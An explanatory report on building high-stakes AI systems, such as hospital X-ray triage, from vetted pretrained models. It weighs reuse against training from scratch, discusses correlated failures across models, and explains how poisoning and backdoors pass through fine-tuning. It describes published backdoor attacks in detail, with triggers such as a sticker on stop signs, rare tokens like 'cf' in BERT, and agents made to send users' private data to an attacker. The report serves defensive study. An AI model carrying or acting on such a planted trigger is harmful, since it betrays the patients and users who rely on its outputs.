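# Building high-stakes AI systems from preapproved, pretested and hardened pretrained models

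## What preapproved, pretested and hardened models are

A pretrained model is an AI model that one developer has trained on broad data and that others reuse, either as it is or after adapting it to their own task. Many AI systems are built on pretrained models because few organisations have the data, computing power and skill to train a large model from scratch. Where lives or essential services depend on the finished system, one policy is to build only from models that a trusted body has already checked, tested, strengthened and approved. This lets experts check a model once, thoroughly, for everybody, but if they miss a flaw, every system built on the model may inherit it.

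### Training, sharing and adapting a model

A model of this kind is a very large calculation that turns an image or a passage of text into a label or a next word through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic are called weights. They start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. A training program then compares each output with the right answer, works out which way each weight would have to move to reduce the error, moves them all a little, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The model's behaviour is stored in the weights rather than written down as rules, which is why inspecting a model is so much harder than reading a program.

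In pretraining, the developer often hides part of a text or image and trains the model to fill the gap. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label examples by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a small number of models pretrained this way commonly support a wide range of applications. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. A customer who buys access can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot directly examine or strengthen the weights.

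Published models are mostly shared through Hugging Face, an online platform. It hosted about 60,000 models when Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) examined it in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, and now hosts over two million according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). A model package can include the weights, the architecture (the layout of the calculation), a dataset, performance figures, documentation and a licence. Jiang and colleagues also interviewed 12 engineers who used the platform. Most fine-tuned existing models, and they commonly preferred models from large technology companies, whose training data they believed to be carefully cleaned.

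Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The procedure is the same as before, but it starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so a few thousand examples may be enough where millions were needed. The model a project starts from is called its base model. Developers can upload the fine-tuned model to the platform, where it can become someone else's base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models that were pretrained further, and 4 per cent to models compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

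These chains can get long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that one IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. The other 128 all descend from one of those two, so anyone who downloads one of the 128 is trusting at least one intermediate developer as well as IBM. About a third of the 1.86 million models had no model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model does and where it falls short.

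Weights are only part of what people reuse. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers cut its code from 500,000 lines to 500 by switching to neural networks. Those 500 lines relied on other resources, including a code library of 2.5 million lines. Developers typically reuse public datasets and code libraries for pretraining. Anyone who downloads the model gets its weights and the code that loads and runs them. Fine-tuning uses the weights and libraries again, and often another public dataset. The later user may never receive the original training data, but does receive whatever the model learned from it.

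### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

Poisoning is tampering with training data or weights to change what a model does. In Lohn's simplest case, a data collector working for a foreign intelligence agency relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet, and a model trained on the picture becomes more likely to make the same mistake.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a square of white pixels or a particular pair of eyeglasses on a person's face. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning.

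An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to cause a model to make a mistake. The attacker does not have to change the model itself, so controlling who handles the weights does not protect against these attacks.

### What makes a system high-stakes

A system is high-stakes when its mistakes can kill or injure people, or cut off something that many people depend on, and there may be no time to catch or undo the mistake. The stakes depend on how the system is used. If an image model makes mistakes, say, five per cent of the time, that would be a nuisance when sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable when the same model sorts X-rays.

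High-stakes AI systems in medicine include software that helps decide which patient a doctor sees next. Manufacturers already build medical devices on other companies' pretrained models. European and international standards for AI in such devices are still under development, according to *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* by St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues. In defence, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses models to find objects and flag unusual activity in satellite imagery for military analysts. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency had "neither the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. In infrastructure, a model might help balance an electricity grid or control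 a water treatment plant. Transport systems can be high-stakes too. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

High-stakes systems also attract more capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service might spend a year planting a backdoor to blind a military image-recognition system, but a vandal has little reason to put that much effort into attacking a photo sorter. High stakes therefore make a failure more harmful and, at least where someone gains from it, more likely.

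### Three separate properties

A model is **preapproved** when a responsible body has cleared a fixed version of it for stated uses before a project adopts it. The clearance does not extend to a new version, which may have new weights and behave differently, or to other uses. For example, a model cleared to find vehicles in satellite pictures is not cleared to read medical scans.

A model is **pretested** if someone tested it before adoption and the people adopting it can see the results. A pretested model may have performed badly. It also matters who ran the tests, because Jiang and colleagues identified gaps between claimed and actual performance as one of the main difficulties of reusing models.

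A model is **hardened** when someone has altered or retrained it so that attacks, unusual inputs or tampering are less likely to make it fail. The term comes from computer security, where it covers measures such as installing patches and switching off unneeded services. *Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), includes a NIST definition that limits hardening to measures meant to eliminate a means of attack, but OpenSSF prefers a looser one that also counts measures that only reduce the risk. Only the looser definition suits AI models, because retraining seldom eliminates a means of attack. It also matters what a model has been hardened against, because resistance to adversarial examples is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

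A model can be preapproved, pretested or hardened without being the other two, and a careless buyer might still take it for a safe choice. Three invented image models illustrate this. Alder, version 2, is only preapproved. A hospital group's purchasing board cleared it for sorting scans because of the vendor's reputation, but nobody has tested it. Birch is only pretested. A university laboratory put it through a long series of tests and published the scores, several of them poor, but no responsible body has cleared it and nobody has altered it since. Cedar is only hardened. Its developer retrained it to resist adversarial examples and uploaded the new weights the same evening, with no test results and no one's approval.

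Existing approval schemes look at how a model was tested, but they may not repeat the tests. When the NGA (2024) launched a pilot scheme to accredit models for analysing imagery, it described accreditation as an evaluation of a program's development and test procedures. Even a good judgement of how the developers worked can leave a later user without scores showing how the model performs on that user's own kind of image.

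### Where the idea comes from

The proposal for a vetted stock of models goes back at least to Lohn's brief of June 2021, which began with an example from ordinary software. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in a free encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Lohn argued that machine learning relies on shared parts at least as heavily as ordinary software does, and that someone who builds a system from those parts has almost no way to identify everyone who shaped them.

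He proposed that the US Defense Department and the intelligence agencies first list the data, models and libraries that critical systems use most, since nobody has time to examine everything. He thought it was even more important to build a separate repository of "known-good versions of data, models, and libraries", in which researchers could score each item by their confidence in its security and reliability. He saw NIST as the natural body to write the guidelines. If nobody built the repository, he suggested using a list of critical resources with their digital fingerprints as a fallback.

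A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, a sound method will, for all practical purposes, produce a different string. As a fallback, fingerprints are much weaker than the repository. A match shows a builder that the file is the one on the list, but not whether the file was any good when it was added.

A similar idea has since entered official guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the first edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in October 2025. It contained advice on checking a model's integrity but none on keeping a list of approved models. In March 2026 the agency issued a revised and expanded edition jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.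 The agencies now advise organisations to maintain a model registry, a list of specific model versions "verified, tested, and approved for use", and to verify and test each new version before approving it.

This is more modest than Lohn's proposal. He wanted a shared repository for a nation's critical systems, while the eight agencies ask each organisation to keep its own registry. His repository would also have held data and code libraries and graded them by confidence, whereas the registry covers models, and each version is either approved or not. Neither scheme makes hardening a condition of entry, and the agencies treat it as a separate measure. They also let each organisation set its priorities based on its own risk assessment. Neither Lohn nor the agencies measure how many failures a repository or registry would prevent. The case for either rests on the analogy with ordinary software,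 which is a reasonable basis for a policy but is little evidence of how well the tests behind each approval work.

In the agencies' sense, a registry contains only models that someone has taken responsibility for letting in. But Jiang and colleagues, like many software engineers, use "model registry" for an open sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where a model's presence shows only that someone uploaded it.

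### A hospital and its X-rays

A hypothetical hospital wants a triage system that moves the chest X-rays most likely to show an emergency to the top of the radiologists' list. Its health authority has approved one fixed version of an image model as a base for medical imaging, and the hospital builds the system by fine-tuning that version on its own X-rays. If the system ranks a collapsed lung as routine, the patient may wait hours for a radiologist to read an X-ray that should have been read within minutes.

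The health authority and the hospital share the work, which has a natural order. The hospital first decides whether to start from an approved model or train one from scratch. Someone then has to check the origin of the model and its files before any computer loads them, test the model and search it for backdoors, and harden it against the weaknesses that matter for the intended use. The hospital then adapts the model to its own X-rays, which changes the weights and so requires another round of tests. The adapted model also needs its own approval, which someone must maintain for as long as the system is in use and withdraw if a flaw is found.

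## Deciding whether to start from an approved model or train from scratch

The hospital can fine-tune the image model that its health authority has approved, or train its own from random weights. For some tasks, it can also use a cheaper, simpler model, such as a set of written rules or a small decision tree, whose steps a specialist can check one by one. Sharing an approved model usually saves money and may make each system safer, but a single flaw in that model can disable every hospital's system on the same day.

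### What sharing saves

A hospital that reuses a model does not have to collect a vast dataset of its own. Lohn points out that ImageNet, which developers often use to pretrain image models, contains over 14 million hand-labelled pictures. St John Lynch and colleagues think that for some medical devices it might make no sense to ignore pretrained models and train from scratch.

A developer who starts from an approved model also avoids the computing needed to pretrain one. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) reports that pretraining on medical claims took 54 hours for a model with 11 million weights and 232 hours for one with 101 million. The pretrained models were generally better at predicting diseases and prescriptions than models of the same size trained from scratch. But the larger model did no better than the smaller one at predicting prescriptions of two particular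 drugs, so the extra 178 hours of pretraining are not worthwhile for every task.

For a high-stakes system the larger saving may be in testing. Suppose the health authority spends an amount A on testing, hardening and approving one base model, and each of n hospitals then spends c on adapting it and testing the result. Together they spend A + nc. If each hospital instead trains a model from scratch and tests it to the same standard, at a cost of S, they spend nS. Reuse is cheaper when A + nc is less than nS, which is the same as

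n > A / (S − c).

For example, if approval costs $6 million and each system costs $2.5 million to train from scratch or $0.5 million to adapt, the threshold is 6 / (2.5 − 0.5) = 3 systems. With three systems, both routes cost $7.5 million. With four, reuse costs $8 million and training from scratch costs $10 million. With ten, reuse costs $11 million and training from scratch costs $25 million.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the approved model suits the hospitals' work poorly and adaptation costs $1.5 million, reuse pays only if more than six systems share the model. The threshold is also six if the authority has to approve a second version before the first has paid for itself, because that doubles A. If a simpler model would do the job for $0.7 million, reuse pays only with more than 30 systems. S must also include the cost of proper tests, or training from scratch will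 look cheaper than it should.

The decision also depends on who pays. A hospital that contributes nothing towards A only compares c with S, so it may choose reuse even when this loses money for the health service as a whole.

Another argument for sharing is that more people can notice faults in a widely used model. Experience with software gives this argument mixed support. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for years even though it affected many websites. Lohn also describes how attackers put a secret password into the firewalls of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. Customers worldwide used the firewalls, but nobody noticed the password for two years because it looked like leftover debugging code.

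Many users are good at finding faults that show up in ordinary work, such as poor results with one make of scanner, if someone collects their reports. They are much less likely to find a backdoor, since they would have to trigger it by accident.

### Whether pretraining makes a model more robust

In 2018 a group of researchers argued that pretraining mostly saved time, because image models they trained from scratch for long enough reached about the same accuracy as pretrained ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that accuracy on ordinary images was too narrow a measure. They used adversarial training, which alters the training images at each step to make the model err, then trains the model on the altered images.

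Their first test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A model with normal training classified 96 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly and none of the adversarial ones. Adversarial training from scratch raised the score on adversarial photographs to 45.8 per cent but lowered the score on unaltered ones to 87.3 per cent. The researchers then pretrained a model adversarially on a shrunken version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10 in only five passes through the photographs. That model scored 57.4 per cent on adversarial photographs and 87.1 per cent on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the same method raised the adversarial score from 24.3 to 33.5 per cent and again left accuracy on unaltered photographs almost unchanged.

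Pretraining made the model substantially more robust only when the researchers included adversarial attacks in it. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a pretrained model resists adversarial examples. Even the best CIFAR-10 model failed on more than four in ten adversarial images, which is far too high a failure rate for a system that someone wants to attack.

Pretraining without attacks did help with wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced growing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Averaged over all levels of corruption, the error was 28.7 per cent for models trained from scratch and 15.9 per cent for pretrained ones. This could matter to a hospital that takes its labels from old reports, some of which are wrong.

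Later work has narrowed the claim. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 image models trained from scratch with 55 pretrained ones, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models did much better on sketches of the same kinds of objects than their accuracy on ImageNet would predict. On new photographs similar to the originals, none exceeded the predicted accuracy by more than 1.8 per cent.

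Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a proof about logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. After fine-tuning, the model's weights are the sum of a part determined by the fine-tuning data alone and the part of the starting weights that lies in directions along which those data never vary. Pretraining can therefore change how the model treats inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but not how it treats familiar ones. Their experiments with large image models followed roughly the same pattern.

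So a pretrained base may well help the hospital when a new scanner produces unfamiliar-looking images, but it will not help much if the hospital's own records are misleading. Suppose most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs were taken after a doctor had put in a chest drain. A fine-tuned model could learn to look for the drain and miss the untreated patients, who are the urgent ones. The remedy is better fine-tuning data, though not necessarily a lot of it. In a test on hair colour, Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust model from 64 carefully balanced photographs than from an entire large collection of celebrity faces.

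The choice also depends on how much fine-tuning a developer can do. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained image models after adversarial fine-tuning on six small datasets. When the fine-tuning was brief, or changed only the final layer, adversarially pretrained models took the top three places. After fifty passes through the data, a model with ordinary pretraining on a large collection came first, and the best adversarially pretrained one came ninth. Starting from an already hardened model therefore seems most useful to organisations that can do little hardening themselves. The comparison included no models trained from scratch, so it cannot show whether reusing a pretrained model is better than training from scratch.

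### What the developer cannot see, and what may not fit

Janiesch, Zschech and Heinrich (2021) argued most directly against reuse in *Machine learning and deep learning*, an introduction for business researchers. They concluded that reusing publicly available models "may not be an option" where stakes are high. They warned that a model from an outside source might be biased or contain a backdoor that made it misclassify medical images, and that a government might interfere with a model to redirect or suppress its predictions. They still recommended that firms adapt existing models if they could not afford to train their own.

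They gave no estimate of how often public models carry such flaws, so their argument rests on what could happen. Their objection also applies only to models whose makers the user has no reason to trust, since in the same passage they approve of large companies adapting their own general models. An approving body can answer part of this objection if it can examine how the developer trained the model. If it receives only the weights, it is in much the same position as anyone else. Publishing the training data does not fully answer the objection either, because, as Lohn notes, a developer could train on a malicious dataset and then publish a clean one.

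Even an honest model can be a poor fit for the task. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two models on 100 scans of patients with abdominal injuries, 42 of whom had an injured bowel. MedCLIP, a pretrained medical model, caught 38 of the 42 injuries but raised false alarms on 39 of the other 58 scans. A model that Team Oxygen built for the task raised only seven false alarms but missed 25 injuries. Both scored 0.64 on a common overall measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. That score doesn't show how differently the models would perform in an emergency department, where MedCLIP would overwhelm staff with false alarms and Team Oxygen's model would lead staff to send injured patients home.

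A pretrained model can suit a task poorly because of what it learned in pretraining. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites research on models for examining tissue slides, many of which had learned the peculiarities of particular medical centres more strongly than the biology. St John Lynch and colleagues quote Microsoft's warning that its healthcare models are not meant for clinical use as they stand.

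Pretraining may add little in some fields. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines genomics, satellite imaging and time series such as sensor readings. In all three, fairly simple models trained only on data from the task matched or beat the latest pretrained ones. Newer pretrained models may have overtaken them, and in the Japanese claims study the best pretrained model for each task did beat LGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. The sensible course is to train a small model, tune it carefully and compare it with the approved one on the organisation's own data, which costs little compared with the whole project.

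### Poison in the training data

A developer who trains from scratch instead of reusing a model may still end up with a backdoor, because hardly anyone trains a large model entirely on their own data. Language model developers take most of their text from the public web, which strangers can edit and an attacker may be able to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much poisoned data this would take. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They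 repeated every run three times and varied the amount of clean text in some runs, training 72 models in total.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on much more of it. On these results, a model's size does not protect it in this way.

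Producing gibberish is a crude attack, and a subtler one might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The study is a good argument against collecting text from the web as a way to avoid other people's models. It applies much less to a hospital that trains a small image model on X-rays from its own machines, because an outsider cannot easily insert 250 images into those records. Even a developer who trains on web text has one advantage over someone who downloads finished weights, because the developer can search the training data. A few hundred planted documents are hard to find in a collection that size, but an approving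 body that searches once on behalf of everybody can afford to spend more on the search than a single project could.

A hospital that adapts someone else's model also needs to check its own data, because both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data can be poisoned. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

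### When ten systems share one flaw

Suppose ten hospitals each need a triage system. They can share one approved base model, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that the tests missed, or each can train its own model, with a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The second figure is higher because no single hospital can test as thoroughly as the health authority. The figures are illustrative. Assume that a flaw in the shared model reaches all ten systems, that adapting the model adds no new flaws, and that flaws in the separate models are independent.

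On average, sharing gives 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 flawed systems and separate training gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The chance that at least one hospital has a flawed system is 2 per cent with sharing and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, with separate models. Sharing is much safer by both measures. But the chance that all ten hospitals have flawed systems is 2 per cent with sharing and 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, with separate models.

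Which of these numbers should decide the choice depends on how harm grows with the number of flawed systems. If ten flawed systems do ten times the harm of one, only the average number of flawed systems matters, and the hospitals should share a model. Harm will often grow faster than that, because neighbouring hospitals can take some of the urgent patients when one hospital's system fails, but not when all ten fail. If harm grows with the square of the number of flawed systems, ten do a hundred times the harm of one. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 100 = 2 units with the shared model and 0.725 with separate ones. The shared model would need a flaw rate below about 0.7 per cent to do better.

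Economists and computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than less accurate judgements made independently. The ten hospitals could have the same problem, because each one, looking only at its own patients, rightly prefers a 2 per cent risk to a 5 per cent one.

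### How independent separate models really are

The figure of one in ten trillion is suspect because it depends entirely on the assumption that separately trained models fail independently, and recent measurements suggest that they often don't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 language models, including 71 that were tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two of these 71 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs in which both models were accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on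 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

The effect of correlation on joint failure is easy to calculate for two systems. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each one fails and ρ the correlation between their failures, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement when the two rates are equal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula:

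P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two systems each fail 5 per cent of the time and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail together 0.25 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, both fail about 1.5 per cent of the time, six times as often. Gorbett and colleagues found this correlation, in one of their tests, between language models from different families that were judging whether statements were true. Models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36. Yet the accuracy of each model mattered more than its family. Choosing models from different families made little difference to the share of false statements that both accepted, which fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

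Errors are also correlated in larger groups of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A formula from survey statistics, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], converts the average correlation ρ between k models into an equivalent number of independent models. For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, it gives 2.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of a single model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The tasks differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but nine different models seem to provide surprisingly little more variety than ten copies of one.

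Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations alone cannot determine how often a whole group fails, which is the rate a planner most needs to know.

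One objection is that the models in these studies may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as a whole class can miss the hardest exam question without copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large sets of results with a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their second experiment shows that this correction can hide real correlation. They trained 40 models of one type to predict people's incomes and compared them only with one another. The models looked independent because the method attributed their common mistakes to difficult cases. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other types of model to the comparison. They say they cannot yet tell whether the language models in one of the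 two datasets make the same mistakes because the questions are hard or because the models are alike.

All ten systems may fail on the same X-ray because it is intrinsically hard to read or because their developers all used the same training data. The result is the same for the patient, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because buying a different model can help only if it fails on different cases.

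All of these measurements concern ordinary mistakes by language models, and a serious flaw in an image model may behave differently. A backdoor that someone plants in one hospital's model should affect only that hospital, but a poisoned public dataset that all ten hospitals use could put the same backdoor in every model. The last row of the table shows the effect of even a small shared risk. It assumes that one percentage point of each separate model's 5 per cent risk comes from a common source of this kind, which affects all ten models or none.

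| Illustrative arrangement for ten hospitals | Average number of flawed systems | At least one flawed | All ten flawed | Expected harm if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, 2% risk | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Ten separate models, 5% risk each, fully independent | 0.5 | 40% | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.7 |
| Ten separate models, 5% risk each, one point of it from a common source | 0.5 | 34% | 1% | 1.5 |

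The chance of total failure rises from one in ten trillion to one in a hundred, which is half the chance with the shared model. The ten hospitals would pay for ten separate training projects and accept more than twice as many flawed systems on average, in return for a fairly modest reduction in the risk they fear most. Separate training is worthwhile only if the data, the code and preferably the type of model really differ.

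A fallback that does not depend on the base model can usually protect against total failure at lower cost. If the triage system fails, radiologists can read the X-rays in order of arrival, and doctors can telephone about urgent cases. This is slower, but it works even when every copy of the model is faulty, provided that someone notices the fault and the staff still know the routine.

### Making the choice

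The case for sharing a model is strongest when many organisations have the same task and have a fallback. This applies to the hospital, as long as the approved model beats a small, well-tuned one on the hospital's own X-rays. An operator has more reason to pay for a separate model if its system controls something that nobody can run by hand, even for an hour.

Simpler models deserve more attention than they usually get. Janiesch and colleagues note that these models can outperform large neural networks when the data consist of a limited number of measurements and there are few training examples. They add that a developer may have to accept a less accurate model so that people can understand its decisions. St John Lynch and colleagues give the example of Ada, a symptom checker on the European market. Its makers built it on a specialised medical knowledge base and their own reasoning methods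 rather than a general pretrained language model.

| Option | When it is the better choice | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an approved model | The approval covers the intended use, the model beats a well-tuned small one on the organisation's own data, and enough systems share it to repay the cost of approval | How the work will continue if a flaw disables every system at once |
| Train from scratch | The organisation has enough data of known origin, and either no approved model fits or simultaneous failure would be intolerable | Whether it can test as thoroughly as an approving body, and whether its data and code differ from everyone else's |
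| Use a simpler model | The data are few or consist of a limited number of measurements, and people need to be able to check each decision | How much accuracy it gives up, and who would be harmed by the extra mistakes |

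## How flaws and backdoors pass from a pretrained model to what is built on it

The hospital will fine-tune the approved model on its own X-rays. This changes the weights, but flaws in the base model often survive because training corrects only the mistakes that the training examples expose.

### What fine-tuning leaves alone

Fine-tuning, like other training, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Weights that don't affect the error stay unchanged.

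Two weights are enough to show what this means for a backdoor. Suppose an illustrative model gives each X-ray an urgency score of

score = ax + bt,

where x is 1 if the X-ray shows a collapsed lung and 0 if it does not, and t is 1 if the image has a small white square in the corner and 0 if it does not. The system marks an X-ray as urgent if the score is above 0.5. The base model is still poor at recognising collapsed lungs, so a is only 0.4. An attacker has set b to −5, which makes the white square a trigger.

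For each of the hospital's X-rays, the training program subtracts the score from the correct answer (1 for urgent, 0 for routine) to get the error. It then adds 0.5 × error × x to a and 0.5 × error × t to b. The first collapsed lung scores 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and a rises to 0.7. The second raises a to 0.85, and after a few more, a is close to 1. But t is 0 in all the hospital's images, so b stays at −5 no matter how long training lasts.

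The finished system gives a collapsed lung a score of about 1 and marks it as urgent. If someone adds the white square, the score falls to 1 − 5 = −4 and the patient goes to the bottom of the list. The hospital's test images have no white squares either, so the system passes its accuracy test. A single training image with the square and the correct label would move b halfway to zero, but the hospital could make such an image only if it knew the trigger.

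In a real network, the weights that respond to a trigger usually help with ordinary images too, so fine-tuning can damage a backdoor by accident. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give a formula for when this happens. Let P be the model's error on the attacker's task and F its error on the user's task. One small step of fine-tuning changes P by approximately

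−η ∇P · ∇F.

Here η is the size of the step. ∇P lists how fast P rises as each weight rises, and ∇F does the same for F. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is negative, because the two tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions, P goes up and the backdoor gets weaker. If the total is zero, the step barely affects the backdoor. If it is positive, even benign training makes the backdoor stronger.

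How much of the model the user retrains also matters. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, from partial fine-tuning, which leaves some layers frozen, and notes that partial fine-tuning becomes more practical as models grow. Frozen layers keep any flaws or backdoors they contain, so users of the largest base models may well inherit the most flaws and backdoors.

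Inheritance is also why developers use pretrained models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that it can help a pretrained model with unfamiliar images, but it also preserves the model's response to a trigger that never appears in the new data.

### The first demonstrations

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognise US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They added altered photographs to the training data, each with a sticker on the sign and a false label. When the sticker was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the network classified 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained only on unaltered photographs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it,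 and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

They then simulated a user who downloads a compromised US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user kept the early layers, which pick out features of an image, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of unaltered Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network built on a clean base, so a user who compared the two on ordinary photographs would have chosen the compromised one. With the trigger present, the compromised network's accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other network.

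Gu and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In the US network, some neurons, the small units that make up a layer, responded only to the trigger, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish network. When the researchers amplified these neurons twentyfold before passing the network on, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on Swedish signs with the trigger and to 68.3 per cent on those without it.

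This test was fairly easy for a backdoor to survive, because the user never retrained the layers that detected the trigger. The backdoor also caused a general loss of accuracy rather than a specific mistake chosen by the attacker.

In a harder test, Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, a language model from Google, and then fine-tuned all of its weights on clean data. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf". A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word, and fine-tuning hardly changes the list for a string that seldom appears in the new text. Adding "cf" to one review, which called a film "lifeless", raised the model's estimate of the chance that the review was positive from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent.

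The fine-tuned model judged 92.3 per cent of ordinary film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a clean model, but the trigger made it judge every negative review as positive. The attack worked equally well when the researchers prepared it on a different set of reviews from the one used for fine-tuning. In another test, they used the names of five technology companies as triggers, including Nvidia and Airbnb, which ordinary users would write without any help from the attacker. These triggers also changed every negative verdict to positive.

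Two of their results are more encouraging for defenders. The best attack that left a spam detector's ordinary performance intact got only about 58 per cent of spam messages past it. Kurita and colleagues think this is because spam is full of strong clues, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, which a trigger has to outweigh. Fine-tuning with larger steps and fewer examples in each also reduced the attack's success on film reviews from 100 to 63 per cent, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by between one and two points. But the same settings left an attack on a detector of abusive comments fully effective, at least when the attacker had access to the user's data.

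### Backdoors in newer language models

An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a customer database, can do more harm than a model that misclassifies film reviews. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents send a user's private data to an attacker's server, then examined what happened when an unsuspecting developer fine-tuned the compromised model on clean examples.

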